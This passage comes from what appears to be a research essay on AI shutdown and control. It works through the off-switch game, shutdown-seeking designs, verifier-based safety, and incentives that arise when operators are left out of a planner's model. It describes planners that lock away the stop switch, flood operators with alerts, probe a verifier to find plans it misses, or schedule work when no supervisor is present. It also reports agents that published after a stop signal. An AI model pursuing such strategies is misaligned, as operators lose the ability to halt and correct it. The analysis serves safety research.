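In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stays on the path, so it has no reason to push them and takes the long path. If the person falls in some other way, it takes the short path.

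Designers can set the default by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, by using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or by keeping that part as it is now. Holtman's input terminal agent resembles the last option, since its planning world uses the present signal at every step. The choice matters because experiments alone generally can't reveal path-specific effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. In a hand-written model, they can fix the value themselves.

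Removing an agent's incentive to influence something doesn't stop the agent from influencing it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated programs that recommend articles. Readers became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and the researchers treated those interests as the delicate part. The method slowed the drift in interests without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm.

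An operator's readiness to halt the laboratory may not be stable. A planner could send so many routine alerts that the operator stops reading them, even if the planner gains nothing in its model from the operator's inattention. A path-specific objective would not penalise those alerts.

### What disconnection costs the laboratory

In the laboratory example, the technician halts work at a rate of 10% an hour, and the planner can lower that rate to 2% at a penalty of 0.2.

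| How the model treats halts | Plan chosen | Real worth | Most the planner would pay for the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner can influence them | Action, then long job | 7.97 | 3.17 |
| Their rate is fixed at 10% | Five short jobs | 5.00 | 0 |
| They happen but have no effect | Long job | 3.49 | 0 |

A planner built like Holtman's interlock agent expects 10 from the long job, or 9.8 if it takes the action first, so it doesn't take the action. Like a planner with no halts in its model, it avoids this incentive but makes a poor choice of job. Rainbow's indifference to interruptions similarly leads it, in the warehouse, to take a route that earns 67 points less on average than the detour to the button.

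Fixing the rate is the better of the two disconnected designs here. The planner still prepares for halts by running short jobs, which is worth 1.51 more than ignoring halts. Taking the action as well would lower the plan's value in the planner's model from 5.00 to 4.80, so the planner has no reason to take it. The designer gives up the further 2.97 that influence would bring.

The laboratory may be able to recover some of that 2.97. If the designer knows that an honest status report lowers the rate to 2%, the laboratory can send one every morning as a fixed routine. The designer then enters 2% as the forecast, and the planner chooses the long job. After a deduction for the report, the day is worth 7.97, the same as with full influence. The planner never chooses what to tell the technician, so it can't choose the filter that hides warnings. This works only for methods the designer has thought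 of. A planner with influence could find others, including some the designer would have rejected.

A planner also loses less from being disconnected when people rarely halt it than when they halt it often. If the designer knows that the true halt rate is 1% an hour, both disconnected planners run the long job and earn 9.04. If the action cut that rate to 0.2%, a planner with influence would earn 9.60, only 0.56 more.

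### Making shutdown the goal

Another proposal leaves shutdown fully connected but makes the machine prefer it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers a machine whose main goal is to be shut down, an idea that other researchers had also discussed. Its second goal, if it can't achieve the first, is to be helpful. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a machine defers to people because it is unsure what they want.

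The system would run inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a shutdown button lies just beyond it. Any ability that would worry the builders should also let the system reach the button. For example, the system might shut down as soon as anyone visits a certain website. The best it can do is useful work unless it gains free access to the web or can persuade someone to visit the site, in which case it could immediately achieve its main goal of shutting down.

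Thornley's First Theorem implies that an agent with this preference will try to cause its own shutdown, which is what the designers want here. But Conitzer notes that it might change the world in harmful ways to make its shutdown more certain, or create other AI systems to check that the shutdown had worked. In the laboratory, a planner that wanted the technician to halt it could make its experiments look alarming. Conitzer's answer is to make it easier for the agent to use the exits from the inner sandbox than to manipulate people, but the builders would have to judge correctly which is easier for every dangerous ability.

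The design also depends on what people do after the system shuts itself down. If the system is useful, its owners may strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the system back on without finding out how it escaped. Each time, the system needs greater abilities to reach the button, so it can become more dangerous before it shuts down.

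## What safety loses when operators and shutdown are left out

The shutdown designs above change what a planner can gain from a halt. Designers may also want to add rules about halts, such as "never obstruct the stop button", but a rule can only refer to things the model contains. Leaving out the operator and the off switch can therefore make safety rules impossible to write and make plans worse.

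### Rules need something to refer to

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components. A world model describes how an AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against the specification and produces evidence that others can audit, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

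The specification is a function ψ(π, m) that gives a number between 0 and 1 for each policy π and world model m. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls within a permitted range. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to m. If m has no stop button, no state in m counts as blocking it. A verifier could correctly prove that a laboratory schedule obeys every rule about heat and pressure, even if the schedule leaves the robot arm blocking the button.

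The definition guards against this by requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. But the specification determines how much detail the model needs, so a designer who drops the rule about the button from the specification can also drop the button from the model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. That would make it harder for a designer to drop a rule for convenience.

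Sometimes a designer can write a rule without the variable it seems to need. "Keep the arm out of this corner" protects the button in a model that contains only the arm's position. But this substitute covers only the threats the designer anticipated. It doesn't stop the robot from parking a trolley in front of the button, and it fails if somebody moves the button. A broader rule, such as "the technician can always halt a run", is harder to replace because there are many ways to break it.

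The guarantee also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the option of running a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or putting it in a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They also suggest watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate while the system runs. This would do little to reveal that the model omits a shutdown button, because a model without the button makes no predictions about it that could turn out to be false.

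### Side effects of incomplete models

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews the harm agents do when their models cover only part of what their actions affect. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through a puddle and splash a pedestrian. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house. In both cases, the machine is doing its task, perhaps optimally given the information it has.

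Designers can't anticipate every such effect. Some problems appear only when people use a product somewhere new. For example, the makers of one robot vacuum cleaner learned only after it went on sale in Asia that it could catch the hair of someone lying on the floor. But designers know about operators and off switches from the start, so if a model leaves them out, someone either chose to omit them or didn't think them worth including.

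Many remedies for side effects also depend on the missing variables. Some penalise an agent for changing its surroundings relative to a baseline, such as its starting state. An agent can't calculate that penalty for a button its model doesn't contain. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe two remedies that depend less on the model. In one, people give feedback on harmful actions, and the agent learns a penalty that it minimises as long as its performance on the main task doesn't drop too much. In the other, people rearrange the surroundings without changing the model. Moving the stop button out of the arm's reach would be an example of this, and also of causal confinement.

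A model may need full detail only in some situations. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) studies planners that save time by ignoring some possible outcomes of each action. If an ignored outcome occurs, the planner has no action ready and must replan, which is dangerous if, say, a robot has just slid off the pavement into the road.

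One test used charging records from electric cars at an American university. The planner chose when to charge a car and when to sell electricity back to the grid, without knowing when the owner would leave. The chance that the owner would announce a departure was 20% between four and six hours after parking and 5% at other times. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome therefore never includes an announcement.

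Planning with that thin model left the planner with no action ready in an average of 12 to 20 risky situations, depending on the reward function. The researchers then used the full model wherever the planner had at least a 25% chance of reaching a risky state, and the thin model elsewhere. Failures fell to zero. Costs were 5% to 11% above the optimum, compared with 28% to 39% for the thin model, and planning still took 21% to 46% less time than with the full model.

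The extra detail has to cover the states that lead to danger, because a robot already in the road has no time to prepare. In two other tests, on a racetrack and with a sailing boat, the method always produced fewer failures than the thin model but often did not eliminate them. People also have to describe which states are risky. A designer could apply the same idea to halts by modelling the operator in detail only in states where the planner's actions might affect the operator, but would first have to know which states those are.

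### Adding danger to a planning problem

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested what happens when a planning problem leaves out which actions are dangerous. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 tasks for robots. In one, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table takes fewer actions than putting it in a drawer.

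Each task has two versions. The basic version lists the facts, including the child's position, along with the goal and the available actions. The other version adds a danger variable d, which starts at 0. If the robot takes a dangerous action while its danger condition holds, such as putting the knife on the table while the child is near, the variable changes as follows:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ.

Here δ is the amount of danger the action adds. Otherwise d stays the same. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with d no higher than 0.

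A formal planner that minimises the number of actions would leave the knife on the table in the basic version and put it in the drawer in the other version. Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks for which standard planning programs could find both a safe and an unsafe plan, so once the danger variable was in the model, these programs could find a safe plan for every task in the benchmark. The safe plan typically needed only one more action than the unsafe one.

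Language models often failed to infer the danger for themselves. The researchers tested 23 of them on the basic version of 1,044 harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but produced dangerous plans for more than 28%. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best safety record, with safe and workable plans for about 81% of tasks. Among 18 open models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they were workable, ranged only from 38% to 57%. The tested models were available in November 2025, so newer ones may do better.

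The language models had information that the child was near the table and lacked only the rule that made this dangerous. A variable therefore doesn't make a planner safer unless a rule or goal uses it. If a laboratory planner's model includes the stop button but no rule about it, the planner can plan to block the button, and nothing directs it to keep the button clear. In that respect, it is worse than a planner with no button in its model.

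### Agents that lose track of their limits

Rules can also disappear while an agent is working. When a long task outgrows a language model's context window, the software around the model often replaces the history with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that summary describes the task but omits the operator's limits.

The study ran five models on ten kinds of simulated office and technical work. Agents could always finish the work in an authorised way, but they could also take an unauthorised action, such as changing a live system without approval. Agents whose summaries omitted the limits took an unauthorised action in 62% of runs, while agents that kept the original instructions never did. In a closer look at the four kinds of work with the most violations, the rate was 87% when the summary omitted the limits and 0% when it kept them,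 so summarising led to no violations as long as the limits were included.

In one task from an earlier experiment, an agent prepared a software release and received a signal to stop. In 100 runs the agent was able to violate its limits, chiefly by publishing after the signal, and it did so in 45. Half of the 100 runs used summaries that left out the limits. In another 100 runs, unauthorised actions were impossible and no violations occurred. That second result is true almost by definition, but it shows how causal confinement can work even when an agent has lost its instructions.

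These agents were trying to finish ordinary tasks, with no harmful goal and no adversary urging them on. Ying and colleagues' results show that an agent without information about its operator's limits can override the operator without scheming, and representational confinement does nothing to prevent this.

### How a model of the operator can favour the off switch

A planner's goal can also give it a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

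Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. The robot's options are then worth:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. A planner whose model leaves out the person compares only acting and switching off, so it acts. Including the person makes the planner more useful and easier to stop. This robot would lose 4 by disabling its switch, whereas the planner in the laboratory example gained by making halts rarer.

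The model has to represent how halts depend on the action's value, as well as how likely they are. Suppose it represents the person as allowing 60% of proposals at random, whether they are good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 expected from acting, so the robot acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is never better than the better of the other two options if halts are independent of the action's value. The laboratory's fixed rate of 10% an hour has this form, because it treats the technician's halts as unrelated to whether the work is going wrong.

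Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, when its belief about the action's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows an action of a given value, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the value. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. A model that predicts only how often halts occur captures the loss but not the gain.

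A planner that represents this connection might even ask for a halt. *The shutdown problem* requires that an agent not try to cause people to press its button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement, on the grounds that encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. To do this deliberately, a formal planner would need a model that includes the catastrophe, the operator and the effect of a halt.

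### When deferring stops being worthwhile

The robot's reason to defer depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.05. In this example, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess.

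Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that people shouldn't always have the final say. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident planner could use the same reasoning to bypass a competent operator. Designers can't solve this by exaggerating the planner's uncertainty as much as possible, because that makes the planner less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

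The game also assumes that asking doesn't lower the robot's utility. If asking lowers it by 1, the first robot still gains 3 by deferring, but the robot that is 95% sure does better by acting. Another assumption is that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person. If it could learn from other sources, it might disable its switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide for itself.

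A planner may also know things that its operator doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

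| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The person can't tell old code from new. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 but means refusing old code that works. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even with a shared goal and a perfectly rational person, the best policy sometimes bypasses the off switch.

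If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the assistant defer less.

An agent that never treats a halt as a correction has none of these reasons to defer. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that such an agent gains from making people less likely to override it, even if its goal is human welfare. That goal would rule out destroying humanity but not managing people so that they never use their veto. *The Oversight Game* (2025) instead studies when to apply limited human oversight, an approach that doesn't depend on a robot being unsure what people want.

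### People as a set of possible behaviours

Deferring for the right reasons requires a detailed model of people, which might also help a planner manipulate them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, not least because such a model would amount to a generally intelligent AI. They suggest a compromise in which the world model lists each person's possible behaviours without predicting which will occur. The verifier must then check the specification against every listed behaviour.

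In the laboratory, the list could include a halt at any moment and no halt. The verifier could then check that the reactors end up in a safe state whenever a halt comes, without estimating how likely a halt is. Because the model doesn't represent what makes the technician more or less likely to call a halt, the planner can't plan to be more persuasive to the technician.

This approach is cautious for a rule such as "the reactors stay safe whatever the technician does", but it can fail for "the technician can always halt a run". If the technician's list of possible actions always includes a halt, the model will still allow one after the arm has covered the button, and the verifier will wrongly approve the plan. To make this rule checkable, the model must also include the physical conditions for a halt, such as a clear path to the button.

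Once those conditions are in the model, a planner may have a reason to change them, especially if it chooses the plan with the best worst case. In the laboratory's ten-hour day, the worst case for either schedule is a halt before the first job finishes, which makes the day worth 0. If the planner can lock the cabinet that holds the switch, nobody can halt the work, and the long job is certain to finish and earn 10. The lock is therefore worth 10 to the worst-case planner, but only 5 to one that forecasts halts at 10% an hour, because that planner already expects 5.00 from the short jobs.

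The worst-case planner would not give up 0.2 for the honest status report that cuts the halt rate to 2%, because a halt would still be possible. Planning for the worst case therefore removes the incentive to make halts rarer but strengthens the incentive to make them impossible.

A verifier could reject any plan that locks the cabinet, provided the model includes the cabinet. Designers could also score each schedule as if no halt will come, and separately require that a halt leave the reactors safe. The lock then adds nothing to the score. However, as with Holtman's safety interlock, the planner would go back to the long job, which is really worth 3.49.

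### Planning in a thin model and checking in a full one

Designers can also leave the button out of the planner's model but include it in the verifier's. The verifier then tests each plan in its own model, and no plan goes ahead unless the verifier approves it. Guaranteed safe AI permits this because it doesn't prescribe how a system comes up with its plans. DESPITE has the same structure. The language models planned with the basic version of each task, while the checking program used both that version and the one with danger.

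The planner can't deliberately exploit flaws in a verifier it doesn't represent, but it also won't propose plans whose benefits are missing from its model. In the off-switch example, a thin planner proposes to act, which is worth 2 on average if the verifier approves and 0 if it refuses. Asking the person would be worth 6. Designers can recover the 6 with a fixed rule that sends the action to the person, as the lunar rover's executor waits for permission before an irreversible step. But such a rule would also send the person actions that aren't worth their time.

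Stopping after a rejection is safe but may leave the job undone, so designers have a reason to let the planner revise its plan until one passes. Suppose that 1% of a planner's proposals are safe, 98% are dangerous in ways the verifier detects, and 1% are dangerous in ways it misses. With one attempt, the system carries out a dangerous plan 1% of the time. With up to 100 independent attempts, a plan passes 87% of the time. Half of the plans that pass are dangerous, so the system carries out a dangerous plan 43% of the time.

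| Safe plans | Dangerous, detected | Dangerous, missed | Dangerous plan carried out after one attempt | After up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29% | 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 98% | 1% | 1% | 43% |

The verifier misses 1% of proposals in both rows, but repeated attempts are much more dangerous when safe plans are rare, which may be the case when the task conflicts with the rule.

The calculation assumes that each proposal is independent of the last, but a planner that uses the verifier's answers can learn about the missing variables. Each yes or no carries at most one bit, so 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. The planner might learn that plans fail when the arm rests in a certain corner, and avoiding that corner would keep the button clear. It might also learn that the verifier never rejects a plan because of a trolley. If the verifier gives reasons,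 such as "the arm blocks the stop button at two o'clock", the planner may receive the missing variable directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, particularly for a system that is good at planning. Revising plans until one passes the verifier optimises for the verifier's approval, even if the planner's own goal doesn't include that approval.

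Restarting the planner after each rejection would prevent it from learning from the answers, but it wouldn't reduce the 43%, because that figure already assumes the planner learns nothing. Allowing only ten attempts would reduce the figure to 9%, but the system would find no acceptable plan 82% of the time.

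## How an omitted variable returns through data

Leaving operators out of a hand-written model keeps them out of the planner's calculations only if people also choose the model's numbers. Many planning models take some numbers, such as how often a procedure succeeds, from records of past runs, and operators affect those records.

### The night shift

Suppose the small laboratory's model omits operators, halts and the off switch but includes the hour at which each run starts. Software estimates a success rate for each hour from past runs. The machines work 95% of the time. By day, technicians also halt 16% of runs, whether or not the machines are working, so the software estimates a daytime rate of 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798, or about 80%. At night nobody is there to halt runs, so it estimates 95%.

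A planner that maximises finished samples will avoid its supervisors even though it doesn't represent them. It will move as many runs as it can to the night, because it expects 100 runs to produce 95 samples at night and 80 during the day.

The estimates are accurate, since runs that start at night do finish more often. Like a value-equivalent model, this one needs no variable for operators, because the starting hour captures their effect. The schedule sets the starting hour, so the path criterion allows an incentive to control it, though the starting hour looks harmless in the list of variables.

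Moving runs to the night can still reduce the total number of samples. Suppose one halt in every 100 daytime runs prevents reactor damage that would reduce the laboratory's output by 30 samples. Moving those runs to the night gains 15 samples and loses 30, but a model with no variable for reactor damage includes only the gain. If the technicians respond by staying until ten, the software will learn a lower rate for the evening, and the planner will start its runs after ten.

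El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in reinforcement learning. Agents may link interruptions to particular states and deliberately avoid those states. When there are several agents, one may also learn from another's interruptions. In the laboratory, a new planner that inherited an old planner's records would prefer nights even before anyone had halted any of its own runs.

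### Taking the halts out of the numbers

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that removing the observations affected by interruptions solves their version of the problem if agents can detect the interruptions. The laboratory's designer could likewise delete halted runs before estimating the rates. That would leave 84 of 100 daytime runs, 95% of which succeed, the same rate as at night.

This works only if halts are unrelated to whether a run would have failed. Suppose the technicians are good at spotting trouble, and their 16 halts include four of the five runs that would have failed. Of the remaining 84 runs, 83 succeed, which gives a daytime rate of 99%. The planner now prefers the day, but only because the technicians' halts removed most of the failures from its data.

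The designer could instead set the rate by hand, at 95% for every hour. Even unrecorded halts then can't affect it, but the model also stops learning about the machines. If the building gets cold after midnight and the true rate falls to 85%, the planner will still treat those hours like the evening. It will lose 10 samples for every 100 runs it starts after midnight instead of before.

| Source of the rates | Day | Night | Planner prefers |
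|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 80% | 95% | Night |
| Halted runs deleted, halts unrelated to failure | 95% | 95% | Neither |
| Halted runs deleted, halts mostly catch failures | 99% | 95% | Day |
| Set by hand | 95% | 95% | Neither |

Both remedies also make the planner overestimate its output. For an order of 90 samples, it would schedule 95 daytime runs and get about 76 samples. A separate program could calculate from the full records that the order takes 113 runs by day or 95 at night. But if the planner uses those figures to save machine time, it will choose the night again, because the figures include the effect of the halts.

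Deleting halted runs requires a record of them, so the laboratory has to represent its operators somewhere, even if the planner doesn't. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) shows how detailed such a record can be. Its model of drone navigation has a variable for whether the drone's normal policy or a particular supervisor chose each action. It also includes the probabilities that a supervisor takes over and that the supervisor hands control back after a given number of steps. Halts labeled this way are easy to delete, but there may be no label when a technician only slows a run down.

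The learning method also matters. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common reinforcement learning algorithms ignore a supervisor's changes to their actions, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce reward. Rainbow and A2C differed in this way in the warehouse test. If the laboratory's rates are estimated from all runs, its planner falls into the second group.

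Equal rates make the planner indifferent between day and night, so slightly cheaper electricity at night would be enough to make it schedule the work then. A designer who wants supervision can require risky runs to start between nine and five. That rule needs only a clock, but it gives up the night's capacity for those runs, and somebody has to update it when the shifts change.

### An oracle with no model of itself

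An AI system's own existence can also enter its model through data. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed a system that would learn to predict missing pieces of data, perhaps from the whole internet, without any concept of itself. It would be an oracle, a system that only answers questions. To find a cure for cancer, its users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. Byrnes argued that it would not manipulate people or try to preserve itself, because it would not know that it was a calculation running on a physical machine.

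Byrnes also saw how the oracle could return to its own model. Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and its cancer cure makes the news. If it keeps reading the internet, it will learn about the oracle in Mexico as it learns about anything else, and may even read its own source code. When users ask about Alzheimer's disease, it might answer that scientists in Mexico will get a treatment from their oracle. Byrnes's solution was to ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

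Byrnes maintained that this knowledge would stay in the third person, with nothing in the model marked "me". One of the original examples was an idealised predictor that searches through all computable hypotheses. Byrnes later withdrew it because the predictor selects another algorithm to make the predictions, and that algorithm might have a model of itself.

A commenter objected more broadly that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a search for good predictors may find ones that represent themselves. The commenter accepted that an oracle without self-knowledge would probably be safe, but wrote that "we have no idea how to do this".

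Another commenter doubted that scrubbing the data of anything the system had influenced would work. They had worked for an advertising company that removed personal details from customer data to the legal standard for export from the EU. The company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity down to three people on average. Similarly, the laboratory's starting hours still show when staff are present after every mention of staff has been removed.

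Byrnes replied that a system would need to know both what it is doing and what follows from that in order to plan around its own influence. Scrubbing removes the second kind of knowledge. Byrnes wanted to remove the first by designing the software to keep variables about the world strictly separate from variables about the system's own processing.

A planner can't use that solution, because its model has to list the actions it can take. Byrnes counts an ordinary reinforcement learning agent as self-aware for the same reason. The night-shift planner's model already includes the choice of starting hour, and the records show the consequences of that choice.

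One reply described how this can happen without planning. If many prediction projects compete, those whose answers happen to help them survive will become more common. Similarly, if a laboratory tries several fixed timetables and keeps whichever finishes the most samples, it will end up with one that runs at night, even though a timetable contains no model of anything.

### What competence requires an agent to know

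The commenter argues informally that self-knowledge helps prediction. Two theorems state more exactly what an agent must have learned if it performs well enough.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise a utility U. They assume that the decision affects none of the variables that influence U, and that the best decision depends on how those variables behave. The environment is then changed through "local interventions", which alter a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

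The theorem is that, for almost all such problems, the agent's optimal decisions under every random mixture of local interventions determine the whole causal diagram upstream of U, along with its probabilities. Decisions that fall short of the optimum by up to δ still determine an approximate model. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may lack weak causal links.

The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the best decision changes. Suppose a program decides whether to promise a customer a sample from a given run. It gains 1 if the run succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, so it should promise only when success is at least 90% likely. An experimenter tells it the probability p that technicians will be present. The chance of success is 0.95 − 0.152p, which falls to 90% at p = 0.33, so an optimal program stops promising once p exceeds 0.33. An observer who knows the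 payoffs and the machines' 95% success rate can use that threshold to calculate the 16% halt rate when technicians are present, even if the program has no variable for halts.

This theorem doesn't cover the night-shift planner, whose choice of hour affects whether technicians are present. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and follows a fixed rule without randomness. For any goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

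Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The method gives the agent either-or goals. In the laboratory, one might ask it to start 50 daytime runs, with its first action committing it to achieve either "at most 40 succeed" or "more than 40 succeed". Varying the threshold of 40 and observing where the agent switches goals reveals the success rate.

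With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is 6 percentage points for the daytime rate of 80% and 3 points for the night rate of 95%, so an agent this competent must have learned that the two rates differ. With n = 11, the daytime bound is 19 points, which is too loose to guarantee that the agent has learned this. For a halt that happens once in 1,000 runs, the bound is nearly five times the probability itself even at n = 101, so the agent need not have learned that such halts occur.

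Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes needs no such model, since its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered probabilities that were accurate on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The guarantee requires competence at every goal in the set, but good average performance was enough in this small environment.

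### When the planner is handed its model

Both theorems show that competence implies knowledge. With a hand-written model, the designer supplies the knowledge and then finds out how competent the planner is. If halts affect results and the model omits them, the theorems imply that the planner must fall well short of the best possible result on at least one goal that halts affect. That supports premise 2, that fuller models give better plans, but the designer can still leave halts out of the model and accept worse plans.

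The 2025 method also works on an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model, even if that model is wrong about the real world, and it then recovers the agent's model. If a planner's model had no operators, the recovered model would have none either, however good the planner's search.

The theorems also don't require a model fitted to data to include an explicit operator. The 2025 result concerns transitions between whatever states define the environment. If those states record only the hour and the stage of each sample, the recovered model will contain the rates of 80% and 95% but no explanation for the difference. The result also shows only that the agent's choices encode these probabilities, not that the agent uses them to plan.

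A planner often can't observe its operators, but the 2025 theorem applies only to agents that observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that condition and allows agents that act partly at random. Random behaviour makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn its environment. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents that are competent at a much smaller set of goals.

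*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result about memory, assuming only that the agent performs well on average. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident predictions, an agent whose memory does not distinguish them must do badly on at least one.

Two evenings in the laboratory might give the planner identical sensor readings, even though on one of them the front door opened an hour earlier and an inspector came in. Without an inspector, a run succeeds 95% of the time. If the inspector halts 70% of runs, success falls to 28.5%. If an agent can't tell the evenings apart and must bet on whether the run will succeed, it does best by always betting on success. Averaged over the two evenings, its bets still fall 30% short of the success they could have had. To do better, the agent has to remember whether the door opened, and that memory then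 serves as a variable for the inspector's presence.

Nayebi stresses that the tasks determine what an agent must represent. Theorems of this kind can't show that an agent must make distinctions on which it is never tested. A designer could therefore train a system only on tasks that operators don't affect, but a laboratory that wants samples during staffed hours must also test it on tasks that operators do affect.

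*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the requirement in another way, by proving that a competent agent needs an accurate model only of the actions it can successfully use in each state. A robot that can't reach the off switch doesn't need to know what pressing it would do, but it still needs to know how halts affect the actions it can take. So causal confinement can reduce, but not eliminate, what an agent must represent.

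Partial models also make searching much faster. If a task takes five steps and the planner considers 4 actions at each step instead of 20, the number of possible sequences falls from 3.2 million to 1,024. In a simulated task with three blocks, a robot using a partial model needed fewer than three simulations on average to find a rewarding state, while one using a full model found none in the four simulations it was allowed.

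If a planner's short list of actions omits a necessary one, the planner will never finish the task. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore analyse a version that sometimes tries actions outside the list and adjusts how often it does so. This protects performance, but the planner might then try an action that a designer had left out for safety.

### Models that language models write

So far in this section, data has changed a model's numbers, while people have chosen its variables. Language models can now change the variables as well. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes code that serves as the world model. One system turns the written rules of a game into a Python program that a planner can search. The language model writes the program but doesn't run it, so people can still inspect and test it. A program written from a laboratory's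 manual might include technicians and emergency stops, because the manual would probably mention them.

In some of this work, people still set the vocabulary in advance. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked language models to repair planning models that contained deliberate errors. A repair could add or remove an action's preconditions and effects, but they instructed the models not to add predicates, which represent the facts that a PDDL model tracks. The best model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 out of 1 for agreement with the known corrections, and a conventional repair program scored 0.49.

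Agreement wasn't enough to make the repairs reliable. The tests consisted of plans that should work and plans that should fail, and GLM 5.2's repairs satisfied 82% of them on average. The highest average for any language model was 92%, and that model saw the tests in advance. The conventional program satisfies every test by design.

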